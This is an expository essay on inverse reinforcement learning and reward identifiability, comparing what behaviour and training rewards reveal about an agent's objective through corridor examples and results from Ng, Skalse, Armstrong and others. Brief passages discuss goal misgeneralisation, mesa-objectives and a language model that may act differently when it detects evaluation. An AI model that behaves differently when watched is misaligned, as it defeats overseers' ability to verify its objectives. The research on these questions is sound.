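# What Training on Reward Can Determine About an Agent's Objective, Compared with Inferring It from Behaviour

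## Two ways to learn about an objective: from behaviour and from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a rule scores what happens with numbers called rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which rewards would account for its behaviour. Ng and Russell stated this problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One use they proposed was to find out what a natural system is optimising.

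Inferring a reward function from behaviour generally has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Reinforcement learning has more information, since the training process computes its updates from the reward values themselves. Whether this extra information determines what the trained agent will pursue, including in situations that never came up in training, depends on which objective one means and on what counts as determining it.

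### The basic definitions

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an MDP without its reward function an "environment", which is useful because one environment can be paired with many reward functions.

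Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a coin in cell 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right (a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is). The step that reaches the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of the rewards, each discounted by how late it comes. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coin collects the reward on its fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that wastes two steps gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step.

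The value V(s) of a state is the agent's expected return from that state when it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards, which equals the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. For the policy that always steps right, cell 2 has a value of 0.9. Stepping left from there leads to cell 1, which has a value of 0.81, so the action value of "left" is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and its advantage is −0.171. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest value that any policy could achieve, and Q∗ stands for the action values under such a policy.

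Many textbooks let the reward depend on s and a alone. Skalse and Abate also include the next state, s′, because averaging R(s, a, s′) over next states gives an equivalent two-argument reward only for one set of transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the two rewards may make different behaviour optimal.

### Opposite directions between reward and behaviour

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to the mathematics of reward inference, calls this a kind of duality, in that studying either one requires understanding how reward functions and policies relate.

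An observer who infers an objective from behaviour sees an agent's policy and has to recover the unknown reward function R that produced it. To do this, the observer must assume something about how the agent gets from reward to action, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest model is that the agent acts optimally. Another model, which allows for mistakes, is that the agent is softmax-rational, meaning that it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ∗(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. In cell 2 of the corridor, with β = 10, such an agent steps right about 85% of the time. No simple model describes people exactly, so an observer of human behaviour always works with a model that is somewhat wrong.

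How much this matters depends on the purpose. People often use IRL because demonstrating a task is easier than specifying a reward for it. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a cyclist is optimising. A wrong reward function that produces good riding is enough if the aim is only to copy the cyclist, but not if the aim is to learn the cyclist's objective.

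The trainer, by contrast, is the process, together with the people running it, that scores an agent's behaviour and updates its parameters. *Reinforcement Learning* writes the update as a function that takes the old parameters, the agent's internal state, its action and the reward, and returns new parameters.

| | Observer | Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent's whole policy, or only sampled trajectories | The transitions that the agent goes through in training |
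| Transition probabilities | Sometimes known | Usually unknown, but open to sampling |
| Reward values | None | One number per sampled transition |
| Link from reward to behaviour | An assumed behavioural model | The learning algorithm, which the trainer picked |
| Agent's parameters | Hidden | Open, along with the gradients that change them |
| Choice of environments | Usually none, though Amin and Singh allow it | Wide |
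| Aim | A reward function that accounts for the behaviour | A policy with a high return |

The trainer has the advantage on most rows, but not all. Theorems about IRL often assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in states it rarely visits. Amin and Singh consider that assumption too strong for many settings and also study an observer who sees only trajectories. The trainer's information about reward is always similarly limited, because it covers only the transitions that the agent samples.

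### Training reward, policy and learned objective

When people talk about what an agent "was trained to do", they tend to conflate the training reward, the policy and the learned objective. The training reward is the function that scores the agent during training, usually a piece of code. The policy is the mapping from situations to actions that training produces. The learned objective is whatever objective best explains and predicts the trained agent's behaviour, inside and outside training.

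The usual set-up doesn't copy the training reward into the policy. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an online essay, describes a training loop in which the agent acts for a number of episodes, a reward function scores those episodes, and gradient descent (which adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the score) makes the better actions more likely. A designer could give the agent the reward as an observation, but common methods use it only to compute the update. Deleting the reward function after training would therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

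The learned objective is harder to identify, and the term has two meanings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction. The "behavioural objective" is the one a system appears to optimise, or more precisely the one that perfect IRL would recover from its behaviour. The "mesa-objective" is one that the system itself uses. It exists only if the trained model is an optimiser, meaning that it internally searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective function it represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it runs no search, even though a designer optimised it to keep water in the bottle.

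The two readings already give different answers for an agent in the corridor that follows the rule "step right in every cell". It behaves as if it were after the coin, and an observer could credit it with that objective, but nothing inside it represents a coin or any other goal. An agent may also pursue a goal and still miss it because it is wrong about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this by decoding a map of a grid world from the internal activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. It then judges the model's moves against this map, which the model seems to be relying on, instead of the real grid.

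Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the behavioural reading, which is that everything has a behavioural objective, if only the objective of doing exactly what it does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) address this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory. Either it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, or it came from a "device", a policy with no objective behind it. A policy counts as goal-directed when its trajectories are more probable under the first explanation. They then use Bayes' rule to weight each candidate objective by its prior probability times the probability of the trajectory if the agent had that objective. This rules out the bottle cap, but the result now depends on the priors and on a behavioural model, much as it does in IRL.

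Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists on either reading. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition to the description of its goal. If a black hole replaced the cheese, every path would end in the same place, and random wandering would look just like optimal pursuit. They think looking inside the system doesn't clearly help, because a classifier that detects goals in a network's activations has to learn from examples that people have already sorted by some idea of what a goal is.

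The finest-grained question about what an agent's goal is probably has no answer, but coarser questions can. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same actions in every possible situation, it matters little which one we choose. If they predict different actions in some situation, they differ on a matter of fact, even if nobody has tested it yet. Animal psychologists have long relied on such differences in the reward devaluation test. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes it, experimenters move the water in a maze to a new place and see whether a rat soon stops running to the old one. If it does, that is evidence that the rat represents a goal, and if it keeps going, the behaviour looks more like habit.

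This is why the definition of the learned objective requires it to predict behaviour outside training as well as inside. The definition extends the behavioural reading to situations the agent has not met, so the agent's internal representations count as evidence about how it would behave in them. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser to keep following its mesa-objective when circumstances change, because it computes its actions from that objective.

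### Two senses of "pin down"

The question of whether reward "pins down" an objective has two different meanings. In the first, an observer is trying to identify an objective that the agent already has, and the data pin it down if they leave only one candidate. Observation does not change the agent. An observer who settles on the wrong candidate has a false belief, which further evidence may correct.

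The trainer doesn't have to infer the training reward, having written or chosen it. Training causes an agent to have one objective or another. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* recommends thinking of this as selection, in which reward picks out parameters and any parameters that lead to well-scored actions can survive. In the causal sense, then, reward determines the learned objective only if every agent the process could have produced would have the same one. When this condition fails, the trainer can know the training reward perfectly, make no error of inference, and still end up with an agent that pursues something else.

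An observer and a trainer face a similar set of candidate reward functions. For the observer, these are the objectives that one agent might have, given the data, while for the trainer they correspond to the different agents that training might have produced. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses θ∗ for the reward function used in training and θ for the one the agent learns to optimise. It then examines an assumption, which it traces to Krakovna and Kramar, that the agent is equally likely to learn any θ that would have led to optimal performance on the training states. This is hard to believe as a description of real learning algorithms, which surely favour some candidates over others. Still, inferring θ from θ∗ requires some further premise, whether this one or a better one.

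### A coin at the end of every corridor

Now suppose training consists of many levels, each a corridor of a different length. The state records the agent's cell, the coin's cell and the corridor's length, and in every training level the coin is in the last cell. The reward function "reach the coin" returns 1 when the agent enters the coin's cell, and "reach the end" returns 1 when it enters the last cell. These functions differ in states where the coin is elsewhere, but they return the same number on every transition that training can sample.

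Hubinger and colleagues gave an example with the same structure, a maze in which all the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from a coin at the far right, behind obstacles. Langosco and colleagues later used the game to test what trained agents do when the coin is placed elsewhere.

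*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as possible. The corridor levels meet this condition, and the reward for reaching the end is also 1 under both goals, so the returns and advantages computed from the rewards are the same too. If the proxy reward were 2, the levels would still be non-distinguishing, because the best policy would still be to walk right, but anyone who saw the reward values could tell the two goals apart.

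An observer who watches the trained agent in these levels sees it walk right and stop at the coin, which fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". The trainer has a record of every reward value, but those values don't favour either objective. The two reward functions differ in a five-cell corridor with the coin in the middle, at cell 2, where one gives reward at the coin and the other only at the far end, but no such corridor appears in training.

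## What behaviour leaves undetermined

The objectives "reach the coin" and "reach the end" differ only in corridors that did not occur in training. An observer who has only behaviour faces more ambiguity. Even with the agent's complete policy, the exact transition probabilities and a correct behavioural model, the observer cannot tell apart reward functions that assign different rewards to transitions the agent makes routinely.

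### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

The simplest case is a constant reward. If every transition earns 0, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. In the corridor the constant has to be 0, because a reward of 1 per step would make it better to avoid the coin, which ends the episode. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this degeneracy as a key issue and suggests picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives the observer a definite answer, but no evidence that the agent has that reward function.

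Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a less trivial degenerate solution, which rewards the agent for whatever it does. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other makes the observed policy optimal.

Newer methods have the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses demonstrators of unequal quality, but its candidate rewards still include the constant reward until extra constraints exclude it, and many others may remain even then. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which tries to reconstruct the rewards behind language models trained on human preferences, describes non-identifiability as a central limitation of IRL.

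Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An optimal agent walks to the coin in the same way whether the coin is worth 1 or 5. But for a softmax-rational agent with β = 10, doubling the value of the coin raises the chance of a step to the right in cell 2 from about 85% to 97%. Halving β at the same time brings the chance back to about 85%, so an observer who does not know β cannot infer the scale of the rewards. Not knowing the scale seldom matters, since scaling does not change the ranking of policies.

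Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number (0 for states that end the episode). If Φ is 1 in cell 2 of the corridor and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, the agent gets an extra 0.9 on entering cell 2 and loses 1 on leaving it. It leaves one step later, so the loss is discounted to 0.9 when valued at the moment of entry, and the two cancel. For every Φ and every path, what is added on entering a state cancels what is subtracted on leaving it in the same way. The return therefore changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no policy can affect that amount.

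Shaping can make one goal look like a different one. Let Φ be the optimal value of each cell, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3. The step onto the coin then earns 1 − 1 = 0. Every other step to the right also earns 0, while every step to the left earns a negative reward (−0.171 in cell 2, for instance). An agent with these rewards gets nothing for the coin and is only penalised for going left, yet it behaves exactly like an agent rewarded for reaching the coin.

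Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can lead to suboptimal policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. But an observer usually knows something about the environment, and within a particular environment more changes leave the optimal policies the same, so the observer can't detect them from optimal behaviour.

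One of these is S′-redistribution, a term from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Suppose the floor of cell 2 is slippery, so that a step to the right succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for a success and −5 for a slip. The action values are therefore the same, and so is any behaviour that depends on the reward only through them. The definition also covers transitions with probability 0, so the reward for jumping straight from cell 0 to the coin could be a million without changing the action values. If the reward depends only on the state and action, as Cao and colleagues assume,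 this ambiguity does not arise in the mathematics.

The last kind is a mask, a set of transitions on which the reward may take any value without changing the data. If a wall seals off a side room, an observer who sees only trajectories never learns what the agent would do inside, so the rewards there could be anything. An observer who knew the whole policy, including its choices in the sealed room, would have evidence about those rewards.

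### One free number for every state

How much freedom do these changes leave altogether? Cao and colleagues give an exact answer for an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the agent's choice in each state, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. Such an agent picks each action with probability

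π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

where the values Q and V include future bonuses. It is a close relative of the softmax-rational agent that uses Q∗, with 1/λ in the role of β.

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for Q(s, a) and v for V, one can solve for the reward:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s).

Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. Their Theorem 1 states that v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v, exactly one reward function has v as its value function and the observed π as its optimal policy.

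The main step in the proof is to show that this reward has the value function v. Let g(s) be the true optimal value minus v(s), divided by λ. Substituting f into the equation for optimal values shows that exp(g(s)) is a weighted average, over actions, of exp(γE[g(s′)]). At the state where g is largest, this average cannot exceed exp(γ max g), so max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ < 1, max g must be 0 or less. The same reasoning at the state where g is smallest shows that min g is at least 0, so g is 0 everywhere.

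Counting the unknowns leads to the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers, but the policy gives only |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves |S| numbers free, which are the values v(s), one for each state.

Consider an agent with two states, A and B, and two buttons, "stay" and "switch", which do what their labels suggest. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The observer sees the agent press "switch" in A with probability 0.8 and "stay" in B with probability 0.8. Two choices of v give these rewards:

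| State and button | Observed probability | Reward if v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | Reward if v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| A, switch | 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.223 |
| B, stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.777 |
| B, switch | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.391 |

We can check the last column using state B. "Stay" is worth 0.777 now plus half of the value 2, which is 1.777. "Switch" is worth 0.391 plus half of 0, which is 0.391. Their exponentials are about 5.91 and 1.48, and 5.91 is 80% of the sum.

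The two columns describe different motives. In the first, the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities and neither state is worth more than the other, so the agent prefers some buttons to others for their immediate reward. In the second, both buttons give more reward in B than either does in A, and the agent presses "switch" in A because it leads to B. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty of IRL as separating immediate rewards from future ones. They add that many maximum-entropy methods make this separation by tacitly assuming that the demonstrator does not look ahead, as in the first column.

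The columns differ by potential shaping, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2. This ambiguity is general, and economists knew of it before machine learning researchers did. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, in models of repeated choice with known dynamics and discounting, a person's choice probabilities determine their utilities only up to such a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite to much more general sets of states and actions, and shows that rewards may also change on events that have probability zero under the agent's policy.

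### Why an optimal agent reveals less

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than an optimal one. In cell 2 of the corridor, the agent with β = 10 steps right about 5.5 times as often as left. The logarithm of 5.5 is 1.71, which is β times the difference between the two action values, 0.171. The observer can therefore calculate how much worse stepping left is. An optimal agent never steps left, so the observer learns only that left is worse.

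Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what remains undetermined in each case, assuming unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. Their results cover both kinds of softmax-rational agent, those that use Q∗ and those that maximise entropy.

| What the observer has | What may still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| The policy of a softmax-rational agent (Theorem 3.3) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
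| Trajectories of a softmax-rational agent (Theorem 3.4) | The same, plus a mask of unreachable transitions |
| The policy of an optimal agent that uses every optimal action (Theorem 3.2) | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Trajectories of such an optimal agent (Theorem 3.6) | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits |

Formally, a new reward keeps the same actions optimal when some function Ψ, which serves as the new value function, satisfies a condition for every state and action. The expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s′) must be at most Ψ(s), and must equal Ψ(s) exactly when the action was optimal before. Shaping satisfies this condition, but so do much more drastic changes, such as adding a penalty of 100 for stepping left in cell 3. The optimal agent never steps left there, so its behaviour would not change.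 The softmax-rational agent with β = 10, which used to step left there about 13% of the time, would almost never do so.

The corridor has four cells in which the agent acts, and in each one the best action is left, right or either. So there are at most 3⁴ = 81 patterns of optimal behaviour. There are infinitely many reward functions, most of which rank the policies differently, so many of them must produce the same pattern and can't be told apart from optimal behaviour alone.

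An observer who sees only trajectories learns even less, because an optimal agent doesn't visit every state it could reach. If the agent starts in cell 2 and always walks right, it never enters cells 0 and 1. Cell 0 could then hold a prize of 10 without changing what the observer sees, as long as something deters the agent from collecting it. The prize is two steps away, so from cell 2 it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 0.9 for walking to the coin. The agent would stay away if, for example, the step from cell 2 to cell 1 carried a fine of more than 8.1. Rewards in unvisited states are therefore almost unconstrained, except that rewards on the steps leading there may have to offset them. A softmax-rational agent would eventually enter cell 0, so only unreachable transitions would stay hidden.

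An optimal agent's behaviour is enough for an observer who only wants the best policy in the same environment, since all the remaining candidate reward functions share that policy. A softmax-rational agent's policy also reveals how the reward function ranks all other policies, because two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. The full ranking is useful if, say, a clumsy robot has to choose between several imperfect policies. The fine of 100 would affect the robot's choice, but an optimal demonstrator would never have revealed it.

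### New dynamics, same reward

These guarantees apply to the environment in which the observer watched the agent. Skalse and colleagues show that very little is guaranteed to carry over if the transition probabilities change. Their Theorem 4.2 holds for any true reward function and any two sets of dynamics. For any assignment of numbers to the state-action pairs where the dynamics differ, there is a reward function that has those numbers as its expected rewards under the new dynamics and differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution under the old dynamics.

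With two possible outcomes, this means solving two equations. Suppose an action used to lead to each outcome with probability 0.5 and had an expected reward of 0, but the first outcome now has probability 0.6. To make the action look as if it were worth 10 from now on, someone can assign a reward of 50 to the first outcome and −50 to the second, because 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 0 and 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. If the probabilities shift less, the rewards only need to be larger in magnitude.

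Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a less artificial case. On a slippery grid, an attempt to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. Two reward functions can both give an average of 1 for attempting to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, yet reward opposite directions once the floor is dry. One gives 1 for any rightward movement. The other might give −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal slip, which also averages 1. On a dry floor there are no slips, so the second function always gives −1 for moving right.

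The theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Rewards that depend only on the state and action avoid S′-redistribution, but two such rewards that produce the same behaviour can still produce different behaviour when the dynamics change, because the shaping term −γE[v(s′)] was an average under the old dynamics. Suppose someone rewires the two buttons in the earlier example, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. Before the rewiring, an agent with the first column of rewards and an agent with the second behaved identically. Afterwards, the first agent still presses "switch" in A 80% of the time, which now keeps it there. The second presses "stay" in A about 65% of the time, since that button now leads to B, and in B it mostly presses "switch" to remain. Such differences can also help an observer infer the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour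 under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

Theorem 4.2 is a worst-case result. It guarantees that a badly misleading reward function fits the data, but not that a learning algorithm would select it. An algorithm biased towards small or simple rewards would probably avoid rewards of 50 and −50, but because of that bias rather than anything in the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues similarly remark that when environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias.

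### Strange goals or bad planning

So far we have assumed that the observer has a correct behavioural model. But people make systematic mistakes, so an odd action may reflect either an odd goal or a poor plan. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents all of an agent's skill and biases as a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Behaviour shows only the policy, and the observer has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

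Without further assumptions, any reward function will do. For every policy and every reward function there is a planner that turns one into the other, for example the planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. The proof takes one line, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. They go on to list pairs that fit any policy at all:

- a planner that always returns this policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere
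- a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that greedily takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

Any other pair of goal and planner also has a mirror image that produces the same behaviour. An agent that walks to the coin may want the coin and plan well, but it could equally want to avoid the coin and always choose the action that best serves the opposite goal. Watching it in more environments does not help, because its planning can be reversed in the same way in all of them. In this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguities above.

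Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that an observer can't rule out these seemingly contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour, a few more lines of code can run its planner on its reward to obtain the policy, and then build one of the degenerate pairs from that policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so a sensible account of someone's goals is never much simpler than the account with the opposite goals.

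They also argue that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify human biases in numerical detail. In experiments on anchoring, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to include the correct size of the effect for each. They think that behaviour alone also doesn't determine which parts of it reflect goals and which reflect errors. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

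Armstrong and Mindermann label this second claim a conjecture. The proofs about degenerate and mirrored pairs need only a programming language in which the wrapping and sign-flipping are short, as they are in ordinary languages. The mirrored pair rules out simplicity as a criterion even if the conjecture is false. The practical losses could also be large. If the reward function could be anything, then any policy a helper might follow would, under some reward function, lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice.

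People still judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that an observer given a small set of them could infer the rest from data. Another approach would treat human biases as the best use of limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this would work, because it seems extremely hard to carry out and assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution optimises for.

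An agent's beliefs create a similar problem. An agent that always walks right may want the coin and know it is on the right, or it may want to avoid the coin and wrongly believe it is on the left. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour reveals about an agent's model of the world, and what the agent could do in new situations given the observer's remaining uncertainty.

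### Observers with a slightly wrong model

An observer of people has at best a nearly correct model of their behaviour, and Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models, this does not guarantee nearly correct rewards. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite, and most pairs of unrelated reward functions have a distance close to 0.5.

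Suppose the observer gets the discount factor wrong, using γ = 0.89 when the agent's is 0.9. From a state s₀ the agent can go straight to s₂ or pass through s₁ first. If the reward for the step from s₀ to s₁ rises by 0.9x and the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂ falls by x, the two changes cancel for the agent and its behaviour stays the same, which is another case of shaping. For the observer, they add a bonus of 0.01x for going through s₁. If x is 1,000, the bonus is 10, which may well reverse the ranking of the two routes. Because the agent's behaviour is the same with or without the changes, the observer will infer the same reward function either way, and it can't be close to both of the possible true ones. Skalse and Abate show that this happens in every environment where actions make any difference, however small the error in γ. No standard model can then guarantee a distance below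 0.5. The same is true of an error in the transition probabilities, for the reason the slippery grid illustrates.

Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an error in the assumed discount factor γ is plausible. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. If all the rewards are close to 0, a softmax-rational agent acts almost at random, and negating the rewards barely changes its behaviour. A slight error in measuring its action frequencies can therefore lead an observer to infer the negated rewards instead of the true ones. Ruling out small rewards does not solve the problem, because adding a large shaping term to both reward functions makes the rewards large without changing the agent's behaviour.

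An error in β is harmless in this theory, since it only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about experts who are more or less random than the learner assumes. But *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in practice a wrong value can bias the learning signal or lose it. It tests its method in gridworlds with demonstrators that range from random to optimal, pairing each one with several assumed values of β. The two findings are compatible because the theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, while an algorithm has to fit a limited number of demonstrations.

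Skalse and Abate's negative results also concern worst cases, in which a single bad pair of reward functions breaks the guarantee. An observer who could exclude such pairs beforehand might do much better, but would have to be sure that the true reward function was not excluded too. The experimental evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which tested many models of human irrationality. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

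Some errors come from how behaviour is observed rather than how the agent reasons. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers records that lack something the decision-maker could see, as medical records often do. A doctor's sensible decision may then look like a mistake, and standard IRL will explain it with spurious rewards. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. Agents may also behave differently when watched. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that identifiability results typically assume that an agent's policy does not depend on how the data are collected. If a language model can tell when someone is evaluating it, its behaviour under evaluation may fit several objectives that would lead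 it to act differently elsewhere.

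## What reward values settle and what they leave open

A trainer who wrote the reward function can look up the reward for any transition, but the record of a training run has numbers only for what the agent did. Training updates use the reward function only through this record, so it matters what someone could infer about the function from the record alone. That depends on the kind of feedback the record contains.

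One way to measure the information in feedback is by which reward functions it rules out. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as the set of reward functions still consistent with it. Skalse and colleagues instead compare whole kinds of feedback, assuming unlimited data. One kind is more informative than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and some further pairs. So calculating new quantities from the same data never adds information about the reward.

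### A reward for every transition

A record of the reward for each transition removes most of the ambiguities that an observer of behaviour faces. The first nonzero entry rules out a reward function that is 0 everywhere, and doubling the rewards would double the entries. In the slippery cell of the corridor, the record shows whether a successful step and a slip earn 0 each or 5 and −5, which removes the ambiguity from S′-redistribution. The first time the agent reached the coin, the record would also distinguish the original reward function from the shaped one that gives nothing for the coin and only penalises steps to the left.

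A record of reward values leaves the reward function undetermined only on transitions missing from the data, an ambiguity called a mask of those transitions. The record therefore can't separate "reach the coin" from "reach the end" if the two objectives differ only on missing transitions.

### One return per episode

Often the trainer gets only a single number at the end of an episode, the return. Suppose an episode has two steps and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Rewards of 0 and then 1 give a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and rewards of 0.9 and then 0 give 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9. The trainer therefore can't tell from the return alone which step was rewarded.

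These two reward functions differ by potential shaping, with Φ = 1 in the middle state and 0 in the other two. Shaping adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward for the first step, raising it from 0 to 0.9. It adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 to the reward for the second step, lowering it from 1 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 3.7 that the exact returns of all possible episodes determine the reward up to potential shaping and a mask, which changes the reward only on transitions that no episode could contain. The shaping potential Φ must be 0 in every starting state because shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which would be visible in the data.

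The proof constructs Φ directly. Suppose R and R′ give every episode the same return, and let s be a state that episodes can reach. Any two continuations from s can follow the same opening, so the return from s onwards under R minus that under R′ must be the same for both. This difference is Φ(s). Comparing one state with the next then gives R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so R′ is R with shaping added.

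The ambiguity from potential shaping is fairly harmless, because shaping preserves optimal policies even if the dynamics change. S′-redistribution may not preserve them, but exact returns rule it out because they belong to individual episodes and are not averages over possible outcomes. The shaping ambiguity does matter if the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.9, the reward sequences (0, 1) and (0.9, 0) both return 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the first returns 0.5 and the second still returns 0.9, so an agent with an alternative worth 0.7 would take the alternative under the first and reject it under the second.

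Action values, by contrast, depend on shaping but not on S′-redistribution, so they can identify only the former. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two sources distinguishes rewards that the other cannot, combining them always leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either does alone.

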